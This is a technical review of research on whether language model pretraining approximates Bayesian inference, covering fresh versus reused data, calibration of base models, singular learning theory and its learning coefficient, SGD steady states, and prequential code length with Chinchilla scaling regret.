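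*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model (one with pretraining only) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Training data are therefore plentiful overall but scarce for many individual facts, and a prior can still matter for those.

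Finally, the population loss covers only the contexts that the source produces. In the example at the start of the report, two functions fit the data on A and B perfectly but disagreed about C. If C never appears, even endless fresh observations of A and B leave the odds between the two functions where the prior set them. So minimising the population loss can't determine what a model does on inputs unlike its training text.

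### Reused and fresh data on images

Some years before Aitchison's paper, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared reused with fresh data in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* by training the same network in two settings. In the "Real World", it trained repeatedly on a fixed set of images. In the "Ideal World", it took the same number of steps with the same batch size and learning rates, but every batch was new. The bootstrap error is the gap between the two networks' test errors, whereas the usual analysis of generalisation compares a single network's training error with its test error.

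CIFAR-10 has too few images for this, so the experiment used six million similar ones, made with an image generator and labelled by an accurate classifier. The Real World networks trained on 50,000 of these for up to 100 epochs, and the Ideal World networks trained on up to 5 million in a single pass. Both stopped early if the Real World network's training error fell to 1%. The experiment measured soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the right label.

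The two networks usually reached similar test soft-error, even though one had seen up to 100 times as many distinct images. Nakkiran and colleagues also sampled 500 convolutional architectures at random, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, and the two test soft-errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. In another experiment, they trained networks to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. One group trained on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs. The other approximated fresh data with fewer than eight passes over 155,000 photographs, randomly cropped and flipped each time, and the results were again similar.

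These results suggest a different explanation for why some architectures generalise better than others. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion that could represent every function the smaller one could. Both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. It had the same advantage when trained on fresh data, where it reduced the population loss faster. The usual explanation is that training steers the convolutional network towards better solutions among the many that fit the training set perfectly. On the alternative account, architecture still matters a great deal, but through its effect on learning speed, and the explanation need not involve the volume of weight space that each solution occupies.

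Test loss, however, diverged sharply between the two settings, because a network that keeps training on images it has already fitted develops larger weights and increasingly confident predictions, while the predictions of a network trained on fresh images stay less confident. Aitchison's argument is about this difference. The gap in soft-error was also larger with small training sets or when the images were not randomly altered, and it can be large in linear regression.

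Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested the point more directly in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks, using the same synthetic images. Some networks trained on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, and others on a million fresh images in a single pass. In the run with reused images that they traced in detail, the network was well calibrated for the first several hundred steps, although it was still wrong on more than 20% of test images. By about 1,000 steps, it made most of its predictions with at least 90% confidence. By the end, its calibration error on new images was close to its error rate, as happens when a network is almost always certain, even when it is wrong. With fresh images, the calibration error stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

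Carrell and colleagues found that networks were nearly always calibrated on their training images. The difference in calibration between training and test images was never larger than the difference in error rate. In a single pass, there is almost no difference between training and test data, so this finding supports Aitchison's conclusion about calibration. However, the networks were all small image classifiers with only a handful of possible labels.

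### Batch noise in a single pass

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied the noise that enters training because each batch is a random sample. Many researchers believe that this noise improves the final network by steering it away from poor solutions. They tested whether it also does so when the data are fresh, by training GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on a public web collection called C4, along with two image models.

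When the language model reused about 100 million tokens, its loss on new text at first followed the loss of a model trained on fresh tokens, then levelled off at a higher value. Runs with small, noisy batches levelled off at a lower loss than runs with large ones, as is usually expected. On fresh tokens this advantage disappeared, and larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. Small batches are still worthwhile because each step takes less compute. On the synthetic images, small batches reached a lower error for the same number of examples.

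Large batches might do better on fresh data because they lead to a different and better solution, or because they follow the same path with less noise. To test this, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size of a GPT-2-small run from 64 sequences to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted in time. Reducing the batch size partway through had the reverse effect. They call the shared path the "golden path", the one gradient descent would take without noise. For a simple quadratic loss, they also proved that the average of many noisy runs equals the noiseless run.

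Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so they compared the predictions too. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and averaged it over 32,000 test sequences. After the batch size increased, the model differed from a large-batch model at the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other. The result held when the batch size increased at other points in training, and on images it held even when the runs shared their starting weights.

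This is good evidence that batch noise does not lead single-pass training to a different kind of solution, at least for a small model and a short run. The largest runs took 4,800 steps and used about 5 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Olmo 3's total. The comparison used text from the same collection as the training data, so it could have missed differences that appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

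If batch noise only scatters the weights around a fixed path, it can't spread them over the posterior the way the strong version of the volume hypothesis requires. The differences between runs would then have to come mostly from the starting weights, which fits the basin version better.

The seed comparison leaves one use for averaging that calibration arguments don't cover. Models from different seeds make different predictions, and because the loss is logarithmic, averaging those predictions gives a lower loss than the models have on average. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.69 and 2.30 nats, or 1.50 on average. The averaged probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20. An ensemble would therefore improve on a typical single run even if every member had trained on fresh data. This doesn't show whether it would beat one larger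 model with the same computing budget.

Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowered the test loss in single-pass training on images. Weight decay resembles a prior that favours small weights, so the result goes against the idea that fresh data make every such preference useless. Weight decay may also have helped by making training faster.

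### How well calibrated pretrained language models are

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is well calibrated if no simple adjustment to its outputs would reduce its loss much, even if that loss isn't the lowest possible. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss. Training on the log loss of fresh text pushes a network towards any adjustment that is easy to learn, so the network should already have made this one.

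Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. They sampled 50 answers from each language model to every question in four sets, two of school or competition mathematics and two of factual questions. Another model, or a simple text-matching rule, grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The study included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, with and without further training after pretraining.

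Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. Models that were trained further were often overconfident. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and the version trained on example responses were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between pairs of responses, a method that no longer uses the log loss of text. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first, since a model's probabilities can't reflect its confidence in an answer it has yet to work out.

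One of the factual sets consisted of questions chosen because earlier models found them hard, so calibration extends to facts that models know poorly. This may help to distinguish a single posterior sample from the Bayesian average. For the phrase with three observations of "yes", a single draw from the posterior might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 or 0.5, but over many such phrases "yes" follows 80% of the time. Unlike the average, a single sample is therefore miscalibrated where data are scarce. Pretrained models look more like the average. A network could achieve this without averaging, by learning from millions of fresh examples how often it is right about obscure facts in general. The examples would have to be new to the network, because it would already know the answers to examples it had seen before.

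Good calibration is weak evidence that pretraining has reached the minimum of the population loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives every string of text the same probability satisfies their definition of calibration without any knowledge of language. Aitchison predicts that base models are calibrated, but their calibration would also follow from the much weaker condition of Błasiok and colleagues.

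The evidence on calibration is also mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were worse calibrated than the further-trained versions, across model sizes and three ways of measuring confidence. The comparison covers only one model family, and differences in how confidence was measured may explain part of the disagreement. Format also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that pretrained models are well calibrated and that further training harms calibration, but notes that those studies tested the further-trained models only in a chat format.

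Base models are also poorly calibrated on long passages of their own writing. Cao and colleagues measured the uncertainty of base models as they generated text and compared it with their loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. They tested four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, short stories and code. Uncertainty per token started close to the loss but rose steadily as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories but did better on code.

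Aitchison's argument doesn't rule this out. Single-pass training gives unbiased gradients for contexts from the source, but a model that writes at length soon works from contexts it produced itself. Small errors accumulate in those contexts, and the training loss never penalised the model for its predictions there.

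## The view that a posterior holds only near the trained weights

Some researchers study the local posterior, which covers only the neighbourhood of one set of trained weights. They can do this whether or not pretraining samples from a posterior over all possible weights. They rely on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Most of this work uses the local posterior only to measure the shape of the loss around a checkpoint, but some researchers also argue that SGD itself spreads through a neighbourhood much as a posterior would.

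### Volume near a minimum

In a simple statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to some points, every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and moving away from the best setting in any direction raises the loss. Statisticians call such a model regular. Neural networks are singular, because their weights can change in many ways without changing the function they compute. For example, if a network has two layers with no nonlinear step between them, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving them in the next doesn't change the output.

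Singular learning theory measures this freedom by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. Watanabe showed that as ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In some cases the formula has an extra factor, a power of ln(1/ε), which changes much more slowly. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a version of λ for the region around a single setting of the weights, and this local version is the one researchers apply to trained networks.

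The table shows three losses that each depend on two weights. Lau and colleagues give the examples with λ equal to 1 and 1/4. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the other in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

| Loss near the minimum | Shape of the low-loss region | λ | Volume left when ε falls to a millionth of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
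| w1² + w2² | A disc | 1 | One millionth |
| (w1 + w2)² | A strip along a line | 1/2 | One thousandth |
| w1² × w2⁴ | A cross along both axes | 1/4 | About 3% |

When directions in weight space don't interact, a direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises with the square of the distance, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss stays flat. A regular model with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, and a singular one can have a much lower λ. Lau and colleagues also express λ in bits. Once the excess loss is small, specifying the weights precisely enough to halve it takes about λ more bits, so a solution with a lower λ is simpler.

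Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume at a single cutoff, but λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff approaches zero. So two regions can have the same volume at one cutoff and different values of λ.

### Fit against complexity

The posterior probability of a region depends on its lowest loss and on how much of its volume comes close to that loss. With n training tokens, the likelihood gives each setting of the weights a factor of exp(−n × L(w)), where L(w) is its average loss. Settings whose total loss is more than a few nats above the region's minimum contribute little, so the ones that count have an average loss within roughly 1/n of it. By the volume formula, those settings fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ. If L is the region's minimum loss, its share of the posterior is roughly proportional to exp(−n × L) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

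F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The penalty for poor fit, n × L, grows in proportion to the data, while the penalty for complexity, λ × ln n, grows only logarithmically. As data accumulate, a more complex solution that fits better can therefore become more probable than a simple one, as in the urn experiment of Wurgaft and colleagues.

Suppose region A's loss is 0.001 nats per token lower than region B's, and region B's λ is one million lower than region A's.

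| Training tokens | A's advantage in fit (nats) | B's advantage in complexity (nats) | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 20.7 million | B |
| 24 billion | 24 million | 23.9 million | Nearly even |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 29.9 million | A |

The switch is abrupt. Near the crossover, each extra token raises the log odds of A by almost 0.001 nats, so 10,000 tokens after the two regions are equally probable, the odds in favour of A exceed 10,000 to 1.

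*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to explain how training on good data could still produce the wrong behaviour. There, A is the solution the developers intend, and B is a simpler one that fits the data slightly worse and behaves badly elsewhere. If SGD favoured solutions according to a posterior in which n grew with each step, it would favour B at first. In a run like Olmo 3 32B's, a crossover at 24 billion tokens would come after about 3,000 updates, within the first 1% of training.

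The crossover point also depends on terms that the formula leaves out because they don't grow with n, such as the constant c, and these can be enormous in a large network. If B were also 1% wider than A in each of 32 billion directions, its volume would be larger by a factor of e^(318 million). Those extra 318 million nats would move the crossover from 24 billion tokens to about 345 billion. The formula also describes the limit of large n for a fixed model, and it counts independent examples, while neighbouring tokens in a document are dependent. It is therefore better evidence that a crossover can happen than of when it would happen in a language model.

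### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint w*. They define a local posterior in which the probability of weights w is proportional to

exp(−n × β × L_n(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

L_n is the average loss on n examples, and β is usually 1/ln n, which makes this a tempered posterior. The term with γ acts as a tether, making weights less probable the further they are from the checkpoint. The estimate compares the average loss of the sampled weights with the loss of the checkpoint:

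λ̂ = n × β × (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*))

Why this works is easiest to see in a bowl-shaped region with a weak tether. The samples spread further in gentle directions than in steep ones, and every curved direction adds 1/2 on average to n × β times the excess loss. Flat directions add nothing, so the total equals λ. With a million examples, n × β is about 72,400. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.01 nats above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 724.

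Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starting from the checkpoint w*. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the weights slightly back towards w* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step.

In this method, the researcher chooses the local posterior and runs the sampler, and training supplies only the centre point, so the method doesn't assume that training sampled the weights from any posterior. It works equally well on weights that no optimiser produced. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) followed Lau and colleagues in testing it on networks with randomly generated weights. A reliable estimate of λ therefore doesn't by itself support the volume hypothesis.

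The method assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum, which a pretraining checkpoint may not be. If the sampler finds weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, the estimate shrinks and can become negative. Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which is zero at the checkpoint and never negative. Their version measures how tightly the weights determine the model's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour fits the training text well.

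### How well the samplers work

Researchers can check the estimates against exact values in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinear steps between them and whose λ is given by a formula published in 2024. These networks compute only linear functions, but their weights have many of the redundancies found in ordinary networks. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, including when SGD had found the weights.

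Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks of four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Two samplers that adjust the size of each weight's steps to its recent gradients worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks by their true λ more accurately. The ranking matters because most studies compare estimates between checkpoints and don't rely on the absolute values.

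Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the sampler based on the optimiser RMSProp. When its steps are too large, it gives estimates of λ far above the maximum possible value of d/2, so the researcher can tell there is a problem. The alternative, based on Adam, gets worse gradually without an obvious sign. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses SGLD with RMSProp-style steps to estimate λ for transformers.

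There is no proof that any of these samplers works on neural networks. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed the usual limits. The samplers still worked on those networks, but transformers may contain kinds of redundancy that linear networks lack.

Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. With the usual tether, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made the tether strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the tether. The standard method may therefore not be measuring a neighbourhood at all at this scale. They instead changed one component of the network at a time and used only samples from a region where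 the predictions stayed nearly the same.

### From image classifiers to language models

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. But these networks trained on the same images repeatedly. Vyas and colleagues found that small batches no longer gave a lower loss on text the model had not seen before, so the link between batch size and simplicity may not carry over to pretraining.

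The best-known application to language is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which estimated λ throughout the training of small transformers, alongside their loss, internal structure and behaviour. One model learned to predict text and another learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Plateaus in λ marked the boundaries between stages of learning. This and other studies have found that small language models first learn which words tend to follow one another, then longer phrases, and only later how to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

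Hoogland and colleagues call their findings preliminary evidence of a link between the shape of the loss and how the model develops. The stages could be free-energy crossovers, in which a more complex solution replaces a simpler one once n is large enough. But a model that learned easy patterns first for some other reason would also go through stages in which its weights became more or less constrained.

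Researchers have estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses for use in later training. Ji and colleagues point out that these estimates described whole models, or components whose roles no one had established independently. To get an independent account to compare estimates with, they first studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. They removed or altered parts of the network and observed how its predictions changed. The model predicts the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal continuations too.

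They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks) at each of the 154 published training checkpoints. They wanted to know whether a component's weights became more tightly constrained when removing it began to do more damage. Changes in these two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order. The result held on a separate set of inputs.

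This supports the idea that geometry tracks function in a real language model, but gives less support to λ. The 0.51 correlation was for the trace of the Fisher information, which adds up how steeply the loss curves in every direction and long predates singular learning theory. The correlation also came largely from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it didn't follow a component's growth after the component had become part of the bracket-matching circuit.

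### Whether SGD finds the most probable weights

None of these measurements show that SGD ends up where free energy is lowest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, several of whom apply singular learning theory to neural networks, acknowledge that most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. They use the theory because it has helped guide experiments. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions, although evidence is growing that it does.

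Larsson proposes a mechanism that could produce this preference. The loss w1² × w2⁴ from the earlier table is zero on both axes, with λ equal to 1/4 along the line w2 = 0 and 1/2 along the line w1 = 0. Suppose the weights start on the line w1 = 0, the learning rate is very small and the random noise is equal in every direction. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, the weights wander along that line until they reach the origin, then move to the line with the lower λ and stay on it. He extends the idea to a broad class of losses, but he doesn't prove that the weights converge to this behaviour, and his argument doesn't cover noise that depends on the curvature of the loss.

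SGD's noise usually depends on the curvature of the loss. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows why this matters with simulations of toy models that have one or two weights. In one simulation, a line of equally good minima led to a single point with a lower λ, where the posterior concentrates as data accumulate. The loss curved upwards on either side of the line, so the noise kept pushing the weights off it, and the gradient then carried them towards the point. In another, the curvature was zero in every direction everywhere on the line, so the noise vanished there and the weights stayed scattered along the line while the posterior moved to the point.

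These toy models are far simpler than a transformer, but they show that SGD and the posterior can disagree even when every minimum has the same loss and no barrier separates them. In that case, running SGD for longer may not help, because the noise that would move the weights has disappeared.

### A steady state that resembles a posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, study how SGD spreads out over a very long run. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Late in training, a neural network's weights usually move more slowly than that. The paper compares this to water seeping through soil, where it can move only through the pores. The low-loss regions correspond to the pores, and λ describes how their volume scales.

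A second quantity, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of the available volume. Together, these determine how far the weights move in t steps:

distance ∝ t^(d_s / 2λ)

If d_s equals λ, this is an ordinary random walk. If d_s is smaller, the weights move more slowly. In a region where λ is roughly constant, and if the distribution of the weights eventually stops changing, the probability of finding SGD at weights w is proportional to

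exp(−L_m(w) / D)

In this formula, L_m is the average loss on m training examples, D is a diffusion coefficient that depends on λ and d_s, and a friction constant is set to 1. An ordinary posterior contains exp(−m × L_m(w)) instead, so SGD's distribution is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(m × D), which makes it a kind of tempered posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker add that SGD concentrates in some regions more than the posterior does because it can't reach the others in a reasonable time. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they limit the result to vanilla SGD and to a steady state "if it exists".

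The ordinary posterior depends directly on the number of examples m, but SGD's steady state depends on m only through the average loss. More data therefore makes the posterior sharper, but makes SGD's distribution sharper only if D falls. The steady state also has no term for the random starting weights, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker can multiply it by any prior when they convert it to a posterior. In this picture, the starting weights only determine which region SGD enters, much as in the basin version of the volume hypothesis.

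They tested the steady state on a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They trained it from 500 random starts on 512 points for 200 epochs, discarded the runs that hadn't converged and grouped the remaining solutions into clusters. For comparison, they approximated the posterior with SGLD. Before the correction, SGD put more probability on one cluster than the posterior did. After the correction, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

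Two choices in the experiment weaken the evidence from the close match. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale that D depends on after checking which values brought their theory closest to the SGD results. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, so it sampled the approximate posterior in regions that SGD had already found. The experiment supports a local correspondence but can't show that SGD selects among distant regions as a posterior would.

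The language test used three models already trained on short stories, with roughly 1, 15 and 33 million parameters, each trained for another 1,000 steps. The predicted power law explained about 98% of the variation in how far the weights moved. In the smallest model, the distance grew as the number of steps to the power 0.33, so 1,000 times as many steps would move the weights only about 10 times as far, compared with 32 times in an ordinary random walk. However, many gradually slowing processes fit a power law closely, and this test didn't compare the models' weights with a posterior.

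### How the assumptions compare with pretraining

The theory assumes batches large enough that gradient noise doesn't dominate training, and pretraining easily meets this condition. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives the batch size for the Pythia models as 2 million tokens, and Olmo 3 and Trinity Large used larger ones. But gradient noise also spreads the weights through a region. In the theory, this noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so SGD explores more slowly with larger batches and probably needs more steps to reach a steady state.

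It is unclear whether pretraining runs for enough steps to reach equilibrium. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, but the theory gives no estimate of how many are needed. Hennick and De Baerdemacker list this as an open question. The language models they tested had already converged, unlike a model at the end of pretraining.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that even a small persistent drift, meaning a term proportional to t in the distance travelled, prevents a steady state unless something confines the weights to a bounded area. A language model that is still improving when training stops is probably still drifting. The paper also notes that noisy labels could keep the weights moving indefinitely, and the next token in text is nearly always uncertain.

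The theory also assumes a small learning rate, and the story models were trained at a constant one. Pythia's learning rate rose over the first 1% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Since the noise depends on the learning rate, any steady state would keep changing during the run, and the weights could lag behind it. The steady state also uses the loss on a fixed set of m examples, but each new batch in single-pass pretraining estimates the population loss. The formula could use the population loss instead, but the result would no longer be a posterior given a particular training set.

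Finally, the theory describes plain SGD, but the Pythia models were trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory is incomplete for such optimisers. In their experiments on handwritten digits, λ correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam's adjustments change the geometry in which the weights move, so λ, which is defined by ordinary volume, may not describe that geometry well.

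## The view that pretraining is sequential prediction

In a single pass, the network predicts each batch before training on it. Apart from repeated passages, the recorded training loss is therefore a series of scores on text the network has not yet learned from. Some researchers treat the sum of those scores as the main thing to study. They keep one Bayesian quantity, the marginal likelihood, and don't claim that the final weights are a sample from a posterior. Aitchison's argument needs each example to be a fresh draw from one source, but the sum is well defined for any sequence of text. A repeated document adds less to the total the second time.

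### Losses as code lengths

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can transmit a token that the model gives probability p in about −log2 p bits. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The next-token loss is the same quantity measured in nats, so lowering the loss shortens the compressed text.

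Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with models that had already finished training. The best model, Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, shrank the text to 8.3% of its original size. However, decompressing the text also requires the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights and compressed text together are about 140 times the size of the original. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so the model may have seen some of the test text before.

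A prequential code avoids both problems. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984 that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it made before each outcome, and he formed the word from "predictive" and "sequential". Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, turned the idea into a code for neural networks. The sender and receiver start with the same random weights and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch with the untrained network, which is expensive. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it in exactly the same way, so they again hold identical weights. They repeat this for every batch. At the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained network, although nobody sent any weights. The total length in nats is

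L_preq = −Σ_t ln p(x_t | w_{t−1})

where x_t is batch t and w_{t−1} is the network's weights after the earlier batches. This is the area under the training loss curve.

Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to someone who already has the images. Sending them without any learning takes 166,000 bits. The best prequential code took 45,300 bits. Sending a network's weights first, at 32 bits each, took more than 428 million bits. So networks with far more parameters than labels can still compress the labels.

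Random labels illustrate how sequential prediction differs from fitting a dataset. A network that trains repeatedly on random labels can reach zero training error, as in one of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. But no code can reliably shorten random labels, and memorising them does not shorten a prequential code, because the code scores each label before the network trains on it.

### The link to the marginal likelihood

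The denominator in the formula for the posterior, P(S), is the probability that the prior and likelihood together give to the whole dataset. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. The chain rule of probability splits it into one factor for each observation:

P(S) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Each factor is the probability that the Bayesian model average gives to the next observation after updating on all the earlier ones. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the chain rule gives

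−ln P(S) = Σ_t −ln P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

An exact Bayesian learner's prequential code length is therefore exactly minus the log marginal likelihood.

The four functions from the start of the report can serve as a check. The table uses the same priors and cross-entropy likelihood.

| Observation | Probability under the Bayesian average | Loss of the average (nats) | Expected loss of one function drawn from the current posterior (nats) |
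|---|---|---|---|
| A → 1 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| B → 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| A → 0 | 0.12 | 2.15 | 2.26 |
| All three | 0.034 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.034, which is also the sum of prior times likelihood over the four functions.

The identity also limits the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed function in hindsight. P(S) is a sum that includes P(f) × P(S | f) for every function f, so it can't be smaller than any one of those terms. The Bayesian's total loss therefore exceeds that of f by at most −ln P(f), whatever the data. In the example, "always 1" does as well as any function, with a total loss of 2.5 nats. The Bayesian average has a total loss of 3.4 nats, so its regret is 0.9 nats, within the limit of −ln 0.25, or 1.4 nats. The limit is lower when a good function has a higher prior probability.

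### One set of weights instead of an average

A pretrained network predicts with one set of weights. Predicting with a single function does worse than averaging, even for an ideal learner that draws a new function from the exact posterior before each observation. This learner's expected total is 4.3 nats (last column of the table), compared with 3.4 for the average.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) calculated this gap exactly in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*. At each step, it is the KL divergence from the posterior before the observation to the posterior after it, so it is largest when the observation changes the posterior a lot. The negative of the sampler's expected total log loss is therefore a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Averaging the predictions of several samples before taking the logarithm tightens the bound.

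For linear models and infinitely wide networks, running gradient descent from random weights to convergence on the first i examples gives an exact posterior sample under suitable conditions. Lyle and colleagues used this to estimate the marginal likelihood from training losses, which explains why models that learn quickly tend to have a high marginal likelihood. They trained to convergence again each time they added data, whereas a pretraining run makes one update per batch. They only conjecture that a similar mechanism is at work in ordinary networks trained by SGD, although they found that the sum of those networks' training losses predicted final test accuracy.

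A network trained by SGD still has a valid prequential code length, and exponentiating minus that length gives the probability it assigned to the whole dataset. But this probability is no longer tied to a particular prior and posterior. A Bayesian's assumptions are in the prior and likelihood, while the network's are spread over the entire training procedure. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) treats the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and any data augmentation as parts of the model. Unlike an exact Bayesian, the network can also get a different total code length when the same data arrive in a different order.

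SGD could in principle produce a shorter code than an exact Bayesian learner. If the data came from a function drawn from the prior, no learner could do better than the Bayesian one on average, but real text may not match the prior given by random weights. Blier and Ollivier compared their prequential codes with variational codes, which approximate the Bayesian code by fitting a simple distribution to the posterior. On CIFAR-10, the variational code took 89,000 bits, nearly twice as many as the prequential code. They could not tell whether the approximation was poor or the exact Bayesian code was itself long.

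### The regret of Chinchilla

For a regular model with d parameters, the textbook regret after n observations is

(d/2) × ln n

plus terms that don't grow with n. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The natural logarithm of 1.4 trillion is about 28, so the formula gives 35 billion × 28, or about 980 billion nats. Divided by the number of tokens, that is 0.70 nats per token.

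The actual loss curves of language models suggest a lower figure. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of models with N parameters trained on D tokens with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. The third is the extra loss due to limited data. If the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model with unlimited data stands in for the best fixed model, the data term estimates the regret at each point in training. Integrating it over the run and dividing by D gives the average:

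B × D^(−β) / (1 − β)

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted them. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants made the fit worse. The table uses the original unrounded constants, which they recovered from comments in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

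| | B | β | Data term at the end of the run (nats per token) | Average over the run (nats per token) | Total regret (billion nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 280 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 170 |
| Textbook formula | | | | 0.70 | 980 |

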